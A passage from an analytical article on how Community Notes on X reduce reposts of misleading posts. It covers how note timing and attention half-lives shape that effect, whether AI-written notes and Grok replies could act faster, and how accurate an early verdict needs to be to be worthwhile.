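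Noted posts differ from other posts, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average's views, likes, replies and reposts followed the same course as the noted post's until the note appeared. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

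| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

People became much less willing to repost a post once it had a note, but the post kept reaching readers. Noted posts averaged 2.73 million views, compared with 2.89 million for comparable posts without a note. The fall in reposts and likes doesn't prove that fewer people believed the post, since some may only have become unwilling to endorse it in public.

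*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates a larger average reduction in reposts, 62.0%, using a different method and a much larger sample. For the months that both studies cover, its estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' figure. It also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

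Notes cut later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones. The reduction was also larger for posts with one image (50.7%) than for text-only posts (37.9%). Unfortunately, the AI writer in Li and Bakker's trial had its clearest advantage over people on text posts, where notes had less effect.

### Late notes work almost as well on far fewer readers

Slaughter and colleagues split the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first, which gives the share of a post's reposts still to come when the note appeared.

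| Time from post to shown note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A note's effect on later reposting weakens little over the first two days, but its effect on total reposts shrinks because most of the reposting has already happened. In the last group, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27.0% more, so a note added after two days may even draw attention to a forgotten post. The groups contain different posts, so the table doesn't prove that a faster note on the same post would have had the effect in the first row.

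Half of these notes took more than 23 hours to appear. X has since sped up its software and now automatically attaches a note to other posts with the same image or link, so a later post of a recycled picture can carry the note from the start. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, found that notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared before half the audience had seen the post.

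### When the clock starts

AI writers could shorten this delay, but only the part before the rating. R Street measured a median of 6.0 hours to a verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It timed notes from when they were submitted, not from when the post appeared, and left out notes that never got a verdict. The averages were much longer, at 21 to 22 hours, because a tenth of the notes took about 45 hours or more.

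The wait before the note is at least as long. Zhang, Shi and colleagues found a median of 9.7 hours from a misleading post to its first note in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025). For health posts, the 10.4 hours in *Beyond the Crowd* is probably now an overestimate, since *Better with Experience* (2026) reports medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on whether the post has pictures or video. But rating those notes still took 6.4 to 7.3 hours.

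Adding 9.7 hours to R Street's 6 gives about 16 hours from post to verdict. Medians can't strictly be added, but the total is close to the review's 15 hours. An AI writer that noticed every false post immediately would still have to wait the 6 hours for ratings. R Street found that this wait fell from about 7.5 hours at the start of its study to nearly 5 by early 2026, for both AI and human notes.

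### What each hour costs

How much an hour's delay matters depends on how fast people lose interest in a post. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over 11 hours in January 2023 and again after a day. The median time for a tweet to reach half of its one-day views was 79.5 minutes, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. Most of the tweets had very few views, so these results are a poor guide to viral rumours.

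Posts that receive notes keep drawing attention for longer. If 80% of the audience has arrived within 15 hours and attention halves at a steady rate, the half-life is about 6.5 hours. In Slaughter and colleagues' second group, 28% of reposts were still to come after perhaps 17 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours. These estimates are rough, partly because posts that stay popular have more time to attract a note.

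Under steady halving, the share of attention still to come after t hours, with a half-life of h hours, is

Share still to come = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If a post's spread has a half-life of three hours, which is between that of an ordinary tweet and a viral post, 79% of the spread is still to come after one hour and 25% after six. A note that cuts all later spread by 40% would prevent 32% of the total (0.79 × 40%) if it appeared after one hour, and 10% if it appeared after six. The table repeats the calculation for other half-lives and for the 16-hour delay.

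| Half-life | Note after 1 hour | Note after 6 hours | Note after 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 24% | 2% | Almost nothing |
| 3 hours | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 9 hours | 37% | 25% | 12% |

An AI that writes notes instantly could reach roughly the six-hour column at R Street's rating speed. Reaching the one-hour column would take faster raters, since the writing is already instant. AI writers can help cut the delay from 16 hours to six, which provides most of the possible gain for a post with a nine-hour half-life. A note that appears after six hours hardly matters for a post that fades in 80 minutes.

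The 40% is close to the measured effect on reposts and likes. For views, Slaughter and colleagues measured only 13.5%. With a three-hour half-life, a note would prevent 11% of all views if it appeared after one hour and 3% after six. Nobody has yet measured the effect of AI-written notes on spread. R Street had no engagement data, and people wrote all the 2023 notes.

### Replies come first but reach fewer people

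Other users often object long before a note exists. Zhang and colleagues examined 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts that Community Notes had flagged as misleading, using a language model to find those that challenged a post with reasons or evidence. The median post got its first such comment after about six minutes, and 99.4% of the posts had one before anyone wrote a note.

The six-minute figure is probably too low. In a test on 100 comments, the model flagged 18 where people had found 15, and its score implies that about six of the 18 were mistakes. With more than a thousand comments per post, a false alarm would often come before the first real correction. The researchers also looked for any challenge, accurate or not. Still, by the time a typical note appeared in draft, a post had collected about 70 of these comments on average, and some contained links that a note writer could use.

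Grok is quick too, usually answering about a minute after someone asks. But its answer appears in the thread beneath the question, while a note, once shown, sits under the post itself and stays with it when reposted. Someone who sees the post in a feed and scrolls on won't see Grok's reply.

Suppose a false post will get a million views, with a half-life of three hours, and someone asks Grok about it after an hour. About 794,000 views are still to come. A note that appears after six hours would be visible for 250,000 of them, and one that appears after 16 hours for 25,000. To reach as many readers, Grok's reply would have to be seen by 31% of the people who come after it to match the six-hour note, but only 3% to match the 16-hour note. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach few people, so 31% seems unrealistic, but 3% is possible for a reply near the top of a thread.

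Grok's reply to a post may persuade the person who asked and a few others, while a note discourages strangers from reposting it. Researchers have not measured whether a chatbot's reply reduces reposts. Renault and colleagues suspect, in the working paper that Indicator describes, that people ask Grok instead of requesting or writing notes. If so, those people get answers faster, but fewer posts could get the notes that many more people would see.

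### How accurate a fast verdict has to be

A faster verdict reaches more people but rests on less evidence, so it will be wrong more often. The average changes in trust in He and colleagues' first study allow a rough comparison of faster and slower verdicts. Suppose everyone who sees the post after the verdict appears also sees the verdict, and their trust changes by those averages. A verdict's benefit is then the share of the audience that has yet to see the post, multiplied by the average change in trust in the right direction.

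For a false post with a three-hour half-life, a perfect verdict after six hours gives 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.195. A verdict after one hour that is right with probability q gives 0.79 × (0.78q − 0.45(1 − q)). The early verdict breaks even when q is about 57%, and the table gives the break-even accuracy for each case.

| Post | Half-life of 3 hours | Half-life of 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| False | 57% | 80% |
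| True | 66% | 84% |

If a post fades quickly, a mediocre verdict now can do more good than a perfect one later. If it keeps spreading for a day, waiting is better unless the early verdict is right at least 80% of the time. The agreement rates for Grok on X implied an accuracy of 59% to 68%, which is near or above the thresholds for posts that fade quickly (first column) but well below those for posts that keep spreading (second column), the group that usually includes the most damaging posts.

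Neither verdict has to be final. A system could abstain after one hour, check again after three and publish once it finds enough evidence, much as X's Community Writer revises its notes, but abstaining has its own effect on trust. The calculation also leaves out screenshots, which can spread a wrong verdict far beyond where it first appeared, as happened with the draft note about the No Kings video.
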